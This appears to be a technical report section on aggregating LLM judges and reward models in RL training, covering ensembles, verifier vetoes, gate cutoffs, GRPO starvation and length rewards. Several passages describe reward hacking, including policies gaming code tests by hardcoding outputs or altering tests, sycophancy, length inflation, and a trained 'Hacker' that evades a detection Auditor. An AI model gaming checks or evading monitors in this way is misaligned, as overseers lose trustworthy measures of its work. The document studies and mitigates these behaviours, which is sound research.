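
Kohli's results seem to point the other way, since the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. On one it scored 84.2% against the panel's 77.7%. Kohli argues that a panel easily beats an average judge by smoothing out individual quirks, but that a vote dilutes the best judge when the others are weaker and make similar errors. On the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

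The choice therefore depends on whether the developer can identify the best judge, which requires correct labels for the task. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 items, so a few hundred labelled responses may be enough to measure how alike a set of judges is. That many labels can also show whether one judge is much better than the rest, but not which of two similar judges is slightly better. Without labels, a small mixed panel is a reasonable choice, since five judges gave 90% of the independence of Kohli's full panel of nine.

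Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. These more elaborate ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Dropping a judge sometimes helped more, and on the main dataset six of the nine possible removals raised the panel's accuracy.

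Asking one judge several times is weaker still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that the size of such a jury matters less than how strongly its errors depend on each other. Repetition can remove random variation, and changing the order of the responses can reveal position bias. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest judges in that study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped. Neither method helps if the judge consistently treats a false claim as true.

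### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

Reward models give graded scores, so a developer can combine them without first turning them into votes. The usual rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance or standard deviation to penalize disagreement. A cutoff on the minimum is the same as a unanimous vote at that cutoff, and a cutoff on the median of an odd number of scores is the same as a majority vote.

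The table applies these rules to three responses, each scored by five reward models.

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 from four, 0.1 from one | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 from all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 from all, because all share an error | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

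The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty both rank the second response above the first. The variance penalty does so only if its weight is above about 1.4, because variances are small when scores lie between 0 and 1. Every rule ranks the third response highest.

#### The first ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are merged. In an early example, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) trained several reward models from one pretrained language model, each with different random starting values in the final layer and a different sample of training comparisons.

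Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether such ensembles limit reward hacking. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label the training comparisons, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

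The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, with n up to 12,500. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean reward eventually lowered the score from the large model, but selecting by the minimum or by the mean minus a variance penalty did not. All three ensemble methods improved the final score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

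Coste and colleagues reason that taking the minimum score protects the policy as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate a response. That is correct, but models trained from the same starting point on the same data may all overrate the same response.

#### Shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on both summarization and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

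Reward model ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for an average single reward model. Taking the mean of the members' scores was usually among the best ways to combine them. Taking the minimum was worse overall, though slightly better than the mean with small models on summarization.

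The trained models still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can show uncertainty about borderline responses, but that its members extrapolate in the same way to responses far from the training data.

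The two studies differ partly in how they measured success. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they evaluated with a separate, prompted model than with a reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Coste and colleagues evaluated with the same model that had labelled the ensemble's training data, so their results may be too favourable.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that ordinary training doesn't fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores, so one member's scores can all be three points lower than the others' without affecting its accuracy. The minimum would then always come from that member. To prevent this, they added a term to the training loss that keeps each pair's scores near zero. Subtracting a baseline response's score from each member's scores, as Xu and colleagues do with a single reward model, would also work.

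#### Later work

Later research has reduced the compute that ensembles need but has made less progress on the errors their members share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with several small output layers, and reports results as good as a full ensemble's with less memory and training time. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean performed about as well as using the mean alone. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that members with their own small trainable adapters resist hacking better than members that differ only in the final layer. That result fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that more diverse members work better.

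In *BaseReward* (2025), an ensemble built on two different base models improved accuracy on both image and text benchmarks, and adding one more model raised its text average from 80.7 to 82.7. But accuracy on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that the ensemble would stay accurate once a policy trains against it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are cases of one formula:

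reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. The first response in the table has a mean of 0.74 and a minimum of 0.10, and its reward is 0.68 at β = 1 and 0.26 at β = 0.1. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This simplified version is inaccurate when one member strongly disagrees. At β = 0.05, it gives the first response a negative reward, although the lowest score from any member is 0.10.

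Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's weight as β, so that developers don't have to tune the variance penalty separately. With Llama 2's weight of 0.01, this would mean subtracting 50 times the variance, while Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling by subtracting 0.5 times the variance. The scores are on different scales, but the difference is large enough that developers should still test the penalty. With only five ensemble members, the variance estimate is also off by about 71%.

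### When a deterministic check should overrule a vote

A verifier uses different evidence from the judges, so it can catch mistakes they share. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, measured how much this helps when the verifier gets only one vote. Seven judges assessed 3,241 solutions to programming problems, and the verifier ran the first 20% of each problem's tests. The full test suite determined the correct verdict.

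| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of seven judges | 82.4% |
| Test result replaces one vote on the majority side | 85.6% |
| Test result alone | 87.6% |

Replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the judges split 4–3, which happened on 16.2% of the solutions. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 had wider margins, so a single vote could not correct them. In one 4–3 case, the judges rejected a correct formula for counting certain integers, partly because one judge made a mistake in its own derivation. The formula passed the tests, and counting that result as a vote reversed the decision.

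The results favour giving the program more than one vote and letting it overrule the panel when a solution fails a test. Any solution that passes the full suite also passes the first 20% of its tests, so if the full suite defines correctness, a failed test never rejects a correct solution. This veto would therefore correct some of the panel's errors at every margin and introduce none. A passed test is weaker evidence, since all the errors of the test-only rule were buggy solutions that passed.

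The rule-based mathematics library that Tao and colleagues tested for HERO rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected most correct ones. A developer can accept any answer that a check like this accepts, even if the judges disagree, but should send the answers it rejects to a judge instead of discarding them.

A veto also depends on the program being right. Shu excluded one problem from the experiment because its checker had a known bug. With a veto, such a bug would penalize correct solutions every time, and the judges could not outvote it.

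Programs cannot check many properties, such as the factual accuracy of an open-ended answer. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses cases where judges without a reference text all accept the same false claim. When an acceptance is risky, it also checks the claim against evidence. Checking only close votes would miss these cases, because the judges agree on them.

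## Setting the cutoff and the hardness of the gate

A unit test gives a pass or a fail, but reward models and many judges give graded scores. To gate on a graded score, a developer has to choose a cutoff and decide how abruptly the reward changes there.

### What a policy learns at a cutoff

Suppose a gate pays 1 when a response scores above a cutoff τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The pass probability, which is also the average reward, is

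P(pass) = Φ((μ − τ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the mean is at the cutoff. The slope of the curve shows how much a small rise in the mean increases the pass rate. At a distance of d standard deviations from the cutoff, the slope is e^(−d²/2) times its value at the cutoff. Three standard deviations below, it is about 90 times smaller.

| Policy's mean | Pass rate | Slope (1 = at the cutoff) | Groups of 16 with both passes and failures |
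|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ below the cutoff | 0.13% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 2σ below | 2.3% | 0.14 | 31% |
| 1σ below | 16% | 0.61 | 94% |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 1σ above | 84% | 0.61 | 94% |
| 2σ above | 97.7% | 0.14 | 31% |
| 3σ above | 99.87% | 0.01 | 2% |

The curve is symmetric, so the reward gives a policy far above the cutoff as little incentive to score higher as one far below it.

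If raising the gated property lowers quality, the policy settles closer to the cutoff. Suppose safety scores are normally distributed, and a response gets its quality score as reward if it passes the safety gate and zero if it fails. Quality averages 0.9 when the policy's mean safety score is at the cutoff and falls by 0.2 for each standard deviation that the mean rises. With the mean d standard deviations above the cutoff, the average reward is (0.9 − 0.2d)·Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This peaks at about d = 1, where 16% of responses still fail. If quality falls by only 0.05 per standard deviation, the peak is near d = 1.9 and about 3% fail. A developer who needs nearly every response to meet a standard should therefore set the training cutoff above that standard.

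This model predicts that scores will cluster just above the cutoff after training. No published study appears to have tested this, although a plot of the gate's scores before and after training would be enough. The prediction could fail if the easiest way to pass also scores far above the cutoff, as a flat refusal often does on a safety scale.

### Why a step in the reward is not an obstacle

Verma, whose search agent used a smooth gate, argues that a hard gate "fights the optimizer" because its jump from 0 to 1 makes updates unstable near the cutoff. The formula for the policy gradient shows why the jump is harmless in itself. The average reward is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so

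∇E[r] = E[r · ∇ log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of response y. The reward r only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. *MulFeRL* (2026) derives the GRPO version for a pass-or-fail reward: the update raises the average log-probability of the group's passing responses relative to that of its failing ones. Averaged over the policy's responses, the jump becomes the smooth curve above, which is steepest at the cutoff. Learning should be fastest exactly where Verma expects trouble.

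Noise in the score can still make updates near a cutoff erratic. If a response's true score is 0.02 above the cutoff and the judge's scores for it have a standard deviation of 0.05, it passes only 66% of the time. Two equally good responses can then get 1 and 0, and GRPO will train the model to prefer the first. Averaging four independent readings would raise the chance of passing to 79%. The Llama 2 rule has the same weakness at its jump, where a tiny error in the safety score can change the reward by almost 4.

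### When the gate is nearly always shut

The more common problem is that too few responses pass the gate. At a pass rate of 1%, about 85% of GRPO groups of 16 contain no passing response (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85) and so give no training signal. This is called gradient starvation (*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, 2026).

A strict gate can stop training almost completely. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a strict pass-or-fail reward was nonzero for only 21 of 6,000 responses. With six responses per group, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no rewarded response and so gave no training signal. Some responses that received zero had met most of the grading criteria, with scores as high as 0.92 out of 1. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a reward for exactly matching the reference answer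 stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. After a switch to word-overlap F1, the average task reward was 0.23 by step 5.

The average pass rate can hide how many groups get all-zero rewards and so give no signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that 43% of groups of eight are all-zero at a pass rate of 10%, and measured 18% in its own training. If every prompt were equally hard, 18% would imply a pass rate of about 19%. The true average was probably higher, because a few very hard prompts can produce most of the all-zero groups while the other prompts are easier.

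When a group contains a pass, GRPO gives it a lot of weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each passing response gets an advantage of √(failures/passes). A lone pass among 16 responses gets √15 ≈ 3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. This partly makes up for the shallow slope far below the cutoff. In the normal model, a mixed group moves the mean about as much when the mean is three standard deviations below the cutoff as when it is at the cutoff. The average GRPO update is therefore about 45 times smaller than at the cutoff, instead of 90 times smaller.

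When good responses are rare, one mistake by the gate can also determine the signal for the whole group. If 1% of responses are good and the gate accepts all of them plus 2% of the bad ones, about two thirds of all passes are false. False passes can therefore dominate the signal early in training, even at a false-accept rate that would be harmless later, when good responses are more common.

Sampling more responses helps only partly, since at a pass rate of 1%, 53% of groups of 64 still contain no pass. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so that all-fail groups still produce an update. The paper proves that, on average, this update raises the chance that at least one response in a group passes. But the size of the average update is proportional to the slope of the pass rate, so it is still tiny far below the cutoff.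 There, the policy mostly moves away from 16 failing responses with little information about what would pass.

### Warm starts and partial credit

If a model never passes a gate, a developer can get it to start passing by first rewarding partial success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on programming puzzles in an invented language, so the model could not have seen solutions before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. GRPO made no progress with a reward for passing all tests. With a reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs.

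Sun and colleagues then continued training this partly trained model with the all-tests reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The delay was long because successes were rare. Each step used 768 programs, so at a pass rate of 0.1%, about half the steps would contain a success. No step would contain one at a pass rate of zero, so the warm-up only had to make success possible.

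On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little, but no program ever passed them all. Training first on a different family worked when that family required similar pattern matching, but failed with an equally difficult family based on comparing numbers.

Partial credit makes less difference when some of the model's attempts already pass the gate. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding the share of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward on three models, and repeated the comparison on one of them with a second training algorithm. They trained each model for 768 steps and sampled 16 programs per problem. Partial credit sped up early learning for the main model under GRPO. By the end of training, it had changed the share of correct programs by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points,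 and the chance that at least one of 16 programs was correct was about 2 points lower in all four comparisons. Switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward after 256 steps did as well by the end as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the measure itself, because a slow brute-force program can pass many tests while a nearly correct program with one small error can fail most of them. In groups with no fully correct program, the updates from partial successes often pointed in different directions and cancelled out.

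Other results are mixed. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports 61.0 on LiveCodeBench with partial credit and 59.2 without it, while in Mistral's test, Magistral scored higher without partial credit by about the same margin. Differences this small on one benchmark may be noise, so the best-supported use of partial credit is to get training started when no response passes.

Partial credit also lets a high score on one signal make up for failure on another. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a plain correct-or-wrong reward over its own five-part version because, in groups of wrong answers, the extra parts reward formatting that the model can produce without solving the physics. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports one sweep in which no denser reward produced a larger average gain than rewarding the final outcome alone. Once some responses pass, the developer should therefore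 usually remove the partial credit.

### Hard and soft gates

One convenient soft gate pays the fraction Φ((x − τ)/w) of the reward for a score x, where w sets the width of the transition. Averaged over the policy's normally distributed scores, it pays

Φ((μ − τ)/√(σ² + w²))

This is the hard gate's formula with a larger standard deviation, so softening the gate has the same effect on the average reward as making the policy more varied. With w = 2σ and a mean three standard deviations below the cutoff, the average reward's slope is 16 times steeper than under a hard gate. When the mean is at the cutoff, the slope is 2.2 times shallower. The drawback is that a response one standard deviation below the cutoff still gets 31% of the reward, and one that far above it gets only 69%.

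This suggests starting with a wide gate and narrowing it as the policy approaches the cutoff. The formula covers only the average reward, and GRPO's normalization can still turn small differences between poor responses into full-strength updates.

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared three ways of combining two reward signals when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on multi-part proof problems. A judge decided whether each proof was correct and graded its reasoning from 1 to 5. With the hard gate, a wrong proof received 0 and a correct one received 0.6 plus a bonus of up to 0.4 for good reasoning. The soft gate let wrong proofs keep some of the reasoning reward. The third version added the two signals.

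| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved out of 46 | Wrong proofs with a reasoning grade of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The hard gate ranks higher, but by only two or three problems, which is well within chance. The 0% probably follows from the gate's definition, since a wrong proof can't earn a reasoning reward under it. The 34.2% is more informative because it means the judge often praised the reasoning in proofs it had marked wrong, so a gate that let these grades through would have rewarded bad proofs.

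*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reached the opposite conclusion about hard gates, using a graded reward. Its chat experiments compared GR³'s product R·S, where the length score S is below 1, with a gated reward that was R + (S − 1) when R was above a threshold and R alone otherwise. At every threshold tried, the gated reward led to a lower final task reward than plain GRPO and to shorter responses than the starting model's. The paper attributes this to "optimization discontinuities". The product matched GRPO on task reward and controlled length.

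The direction of the jump may matter more than the fact that the reward jumps. S − 1 is negative, so a response loses reward by crossing the threshold. With the paper's length weight for mathematics (0.33), an average-length response has S = 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, a response with R = 0.69 would keep 0.69, while a better one with R = 0.71 would drop to 0.46. The weight listed for chat is only 0.00133, so the drop there would be about 0.001, which matters mainly in groups whose rewards are almost identical, where GRPO magnifies small differences. The paper did not test a hard gate that adds a bonus, which would make the reward jump up. Its result is therefore evidence against switching on a penalty when a graded score passes a threshold, but only weak evidence against hard gates in general.

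### A soft gate against suspected exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed study of a gate's severity in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They first trained two models against a fixed reward model. One, the Hacker, learned to write responses that score well with the reward model and evade detection. The other, the Auditor, is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good.

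They then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy with PPO on the gated reward

R · A^γ

where R is the reward model's score and γ is the gate's severity. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. The reward model itself scored the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

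Beigi and colleagues varied γ on three exploits: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), excessive length, and gaming code tests by hardcoding outputs or changing the tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Usefulness is a helpfulness score for sycophancy, word overlap with reference summaries for length, and the share of programs that pass held-out tests for code.

| | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
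|---|---|---|---|
| Best γ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward kept by genuine responses | 81.8% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Reward kept by exploits | 6.1% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Exploit measure, ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Exploit measure, gated | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |
| Usefulness, ordinary PPO | 79.2 | 24.1 | 37.1 |
| Usefulness, gated | 78.6 | 25.0 | 38.4 |

As γ rose from 0, exploits fell and usefulness improved. Above the best value, exploits kept falling, but the gate also began to suppress good responses. Code gaming needed the highest γ, according to the paper, because its exploits were more severe.

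Raising γ mostly raises the gate's cutoff and has less effect on its hardness. A response keeps half its reward at A = 0.50 when γ = 1, at 0.71 when γ = 2 and at 0.79 when γ = 3. Sweeping γ is therefore largely a search for the right cutoff, and the best γ probably depends on how the Auditor's scores are distributed.

The soft gate changes the ranking of good responses, because A varies among them. Their rewards before and after gating had a rank correlation of only 0.58 to 0.75. A hard gate at A = 0.5 would keep their order, but would give zero reward to every genuine response that the Auditor misclassified. The Auditor's error rates ranged from 4.4% to 8.6%. Beigi and colleagues did not test a hard gate, so their results don't show which problem is worse.

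With the gate, code gaming was 18.4%, lower than the 32.3% left after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses but still far above the 3.8% rate before reinforcement learning. The Auditor stayed frozen while the policy trained. Beigi and colleagues argue that training the Auditor against the Hacker made it robust to ordinary training. The results are consistent with that, but in a longer run the policy could still find responses that the Auditor misjudges.

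### Choosing a cutoff and checking it again

A developer should measure the check's errors on responses from the current policy, because accuracy on a standard dataset can be misleading. *It Takes Two* (2024) found that its reward model worked about equally well across several datasets but performed poorly on many of the responses that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning. Removing those responses from training improved the results. Samples that pass the gate deserve the most labelling effort, because training makes them more common. Even with 200 labelled bad responses, the estimate is rough, since a false-accept rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

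The cutoff then follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let P be the probability that a response with a given score is good. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − P) times the cost of a false accept, and rejecting it costs P times the cost of a false reject. The gate should accept when

P ≥ cost of a false accept / (cost of a false accept + cost of a false reject)

If accepting a bad response is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the gate should accept a response only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.8. When good responses score 0.7 on average and bad ones 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best cutoff depends on the share of responses that are good.

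| Good responses | Best cutoff | False accepts | False rejects | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.02% | 69% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.4% | 38% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.5% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.52 | 11% | 4% | 12% |

When only 1% of responses are good, the cutoff that minimizes errors leaves almost every group without a signal. Lowering it would mostly reward bad responses. Until more responses pass, better options are a warm start, a graded score below the cutoff, or easier prompts. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) argues for a pass rate near 50%, because that gives a group the most pass–fail pairs. A group of 16 has 64 such pairs with eight passes and 15 with one. The paper keeps the check unchanged and restarts sampling from points partway through earlier attempts, chosen to bring the pass rate closer to half.

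Trying several cutoffs is a useful test of the calculation. *R3S* (2026) used a cutoff to decide which problems to include in translation training, based on how often the model could solve them in English. Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.1% with no cutoff, 46.6% at one sixth, 47.4% at one third and 45.3% at one half. A higher cutoff made the reward more reliable but left fewer problems to train on.

The developer also has to repeat the measurement during training. If the policy improves from 10% to 50% good responses and the cutoff stays at 0.67, the gate keeps rejecting 38% of good responses, while the best cutoff would reject 15%. The policy can also learn to write bad responses that score well on the check. If the average score of bad responses rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and the cutoff is 0.60, the false accept rate rises from 2.5% to 32%. The best cutoff for the new scores is 0.72, but it would reject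 57% of good responses. At that point, a more accurate check would help far more than moving the cutoff.

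## Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Developers want reasoning models to give correct answers without using more tokens than necessary, because every token adds time and expense. Brevity is therefore a natural secondary reward to give only when the answer is correct.

### Why reasoning grows long

A correctness check gives the same reward to a correct answer of 50 tokens as to one of 2,000. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a mistake, so training favours it whenever it raises the pass rate even slightly. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the much harder problems of the 2024 AIME (AIME24), answers shortened from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, possibly because training cut responses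 off at 16,384 tokens, so the longest attempts at hard problems received no reward.

Chat models have a similar problem because reward models often give longer responses higher scores. In the same paper, GRPO with a reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

The last part of a model's reasoning is often unnecessary. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) took problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved, kept only the first part of its reasoning, and told it to answer immediately. The model still solved over 90% of these problems with the first three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Cutting all reasoning in half would therefore lose about a quarter of the correct answers.

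### What a plain length penalty pays for

The simplest remedy is to penalize the length of every response. The reward is then c − 0.3·ℓ/L, where c is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length in tokens, and L is the maximum length, here 8,192.

Every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, but the policy can get a higher average reward on hard problems by giving short, wrong answers. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time with 6,000 tokens of reasoning. The average penalty is 0.22, so the average reward is −0.02. A 300-token answer with no chance of being correct gets −0.01, which is slightly better.

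Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers removes the reward for giving up. With the reward c + 0.3·c·(1 − ℓ/L), the long attempts earn 0.216 on average and the hopeless answer earns 0. But a 300-token guess that is right 17% of the time earns as much as the long attempts, so the policy can still lose 3 percentage points of accuracy for brevity without losing reward.

### The main formulas side by side

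The table shows five length rewards. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the versions of the plain penalty and the correct-only bonus shown here. It describes Short-RL, a 2025 method, as algebraically equivalent to a correct-only bonus. The other formulas come from the comparison in the GR³ paper, which includes the length term of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and a penalty by Arora and Zanette (2025).

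The example group has two correct answers and two wrong ones. All additive terms have a weight of 0.3, and GR³ uses the weight from its paper, 0.33. The group's mean length is ℓ̄, its standard deviation is σ_ℓ, and its shortest and longest lengths are ℓ_min and ℓ_max.

| Rule | Reward | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 6,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | c − 0.3·ℓ/L | 0.93 | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
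| Kimi k1.5 | c + 0.3·k, with k = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min), but never above 0 for a wrong answer | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Correct-only bonus | c + 0.3·c·(1 − ℓ/L) | 1.23 | 1.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Arora and Zanette | c − 0.3·c·sigmoid((ℓ − ℓ̄)/σ_ℓ) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| GR³ | c / (1 + 0.33·ℓ/ℓ̄) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi k1.5's length term never gives a wrong answer a positive reward, but it still gives long wrong answers a lower reward than short ones. In a group of four wrong answers with 1,000, 2,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of +0.96, +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The policy would learn to write shorter wrong answers, however small the term's weight.

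The last three rules in the table give every wrong answer the same reward, so GR³ differs from the other two mainly in how it measures length.

### What happened when wrong answers had a length term

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. They kept the bonus for short correct answers at 0.3 and varied β, the weight of the length term on wrong answers. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, using 5,553 tokens on average. Each cell below shows MATH-500 accuracy and average token count.

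| Step | β = 0, one seed | β = 0, another seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

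Every run that applied a length term to wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Of the two runs without that term, one kept most of its accuracy and used 59% fewer tokens, and the other collapsed.

#### The path through wrong answers

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapses at β above 0 to two effects. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the correctness rewards set the standard deviation to about 0.4 to 0.5. A longer wrong answer then gets a slightly lower advantage than a shorter one, and this small pressure accumulates over many steps. In a group of only wrong answers, the update pushes towards shorter wrong answers at full strength, as in the earlier example of four wrong answers.

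The mixed groups probably contribute little. At β = 0.01, the difference between the shortest and longest possible wrong answer changes the advantage by about 0.02, while correctness changes it by about 2.2. The all-wrong groups better explain why such a small β could matter, because β cancels there, but they are rare. At a pass rate of 20%, 2.8% of groups of 16 are all wrong, and at 70% almost none are.

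The advantage stays bounded as the lengths in a group converge, although Lee and colleagues also claim that it grows without limit. Differences from the group mean shrink along with the standard deviation that normalization divides them by. Their calculation for a group of two gives an advantage of exactly 1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

The paper prints the term for wrong answers as −β(1 − ℓ/L), which penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, but its proof uses −βℓ, which penalizes long ones more. If training used the printed formula, the paper's explanation can't be right. The runs with larger β also collapsed later, which fits the printed formula better than the one in the proof, but with one run per setting, the order could be chance.

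#### The path through correct answers

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse at β = 0 to the brevity bonus, which keeps favouring the shorter of two correct answers. If the correct answers become too short early in training, accuracy starts to fall.

This mechanism may also explain most of the other collapses. A model that solves 89% of problems produces an all-correct group of 16 about 15% of the time, far more often than an all-wrong one. In all-correct groups the weight of the bonus cancels, so GRPO pushes towards shorter answers at full strength. All five runs had this bonus, and the run that collapsed without a term on wrong answers began to fail at step 600, no later than any of the others.

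A rough calculation from the test figures suggests that normalization contributed more to the collapse than the reward itself did. With the 0.3 bonus, the starting model would average a reward of 0.97 per response, the stable run 1.03 and the collapsed run 0.76. The collapse therefore lowered the reward that training was supposed to raise, and a developer who had checked only which trade-offs the reward allows would not have predicted it.

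#### Whether discrete penalties are safe

Lee and colleagues also claim that a length penalty with a threshold, such as subtracting 0.1 from the reward of any response over 4,000 tokens, is stable even on wrong answers. They reason that the penalty's slope is zero almost everywhere, so no continuous pressure can build up. But a policy can learn from a jump in the reward, as it does with a hard gate. If every response in a group is wrong and only some exceed the threshold, the shorter ones still get a positive advantage and the longer ones a negative one.

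A threshold helps because the pressure to shorten responses stops once they are all below it. This prevents collapse only if the threshold leaves enough room to reason. The paper's tables include no run with a threshold penalty, so only the argument supports the claim.

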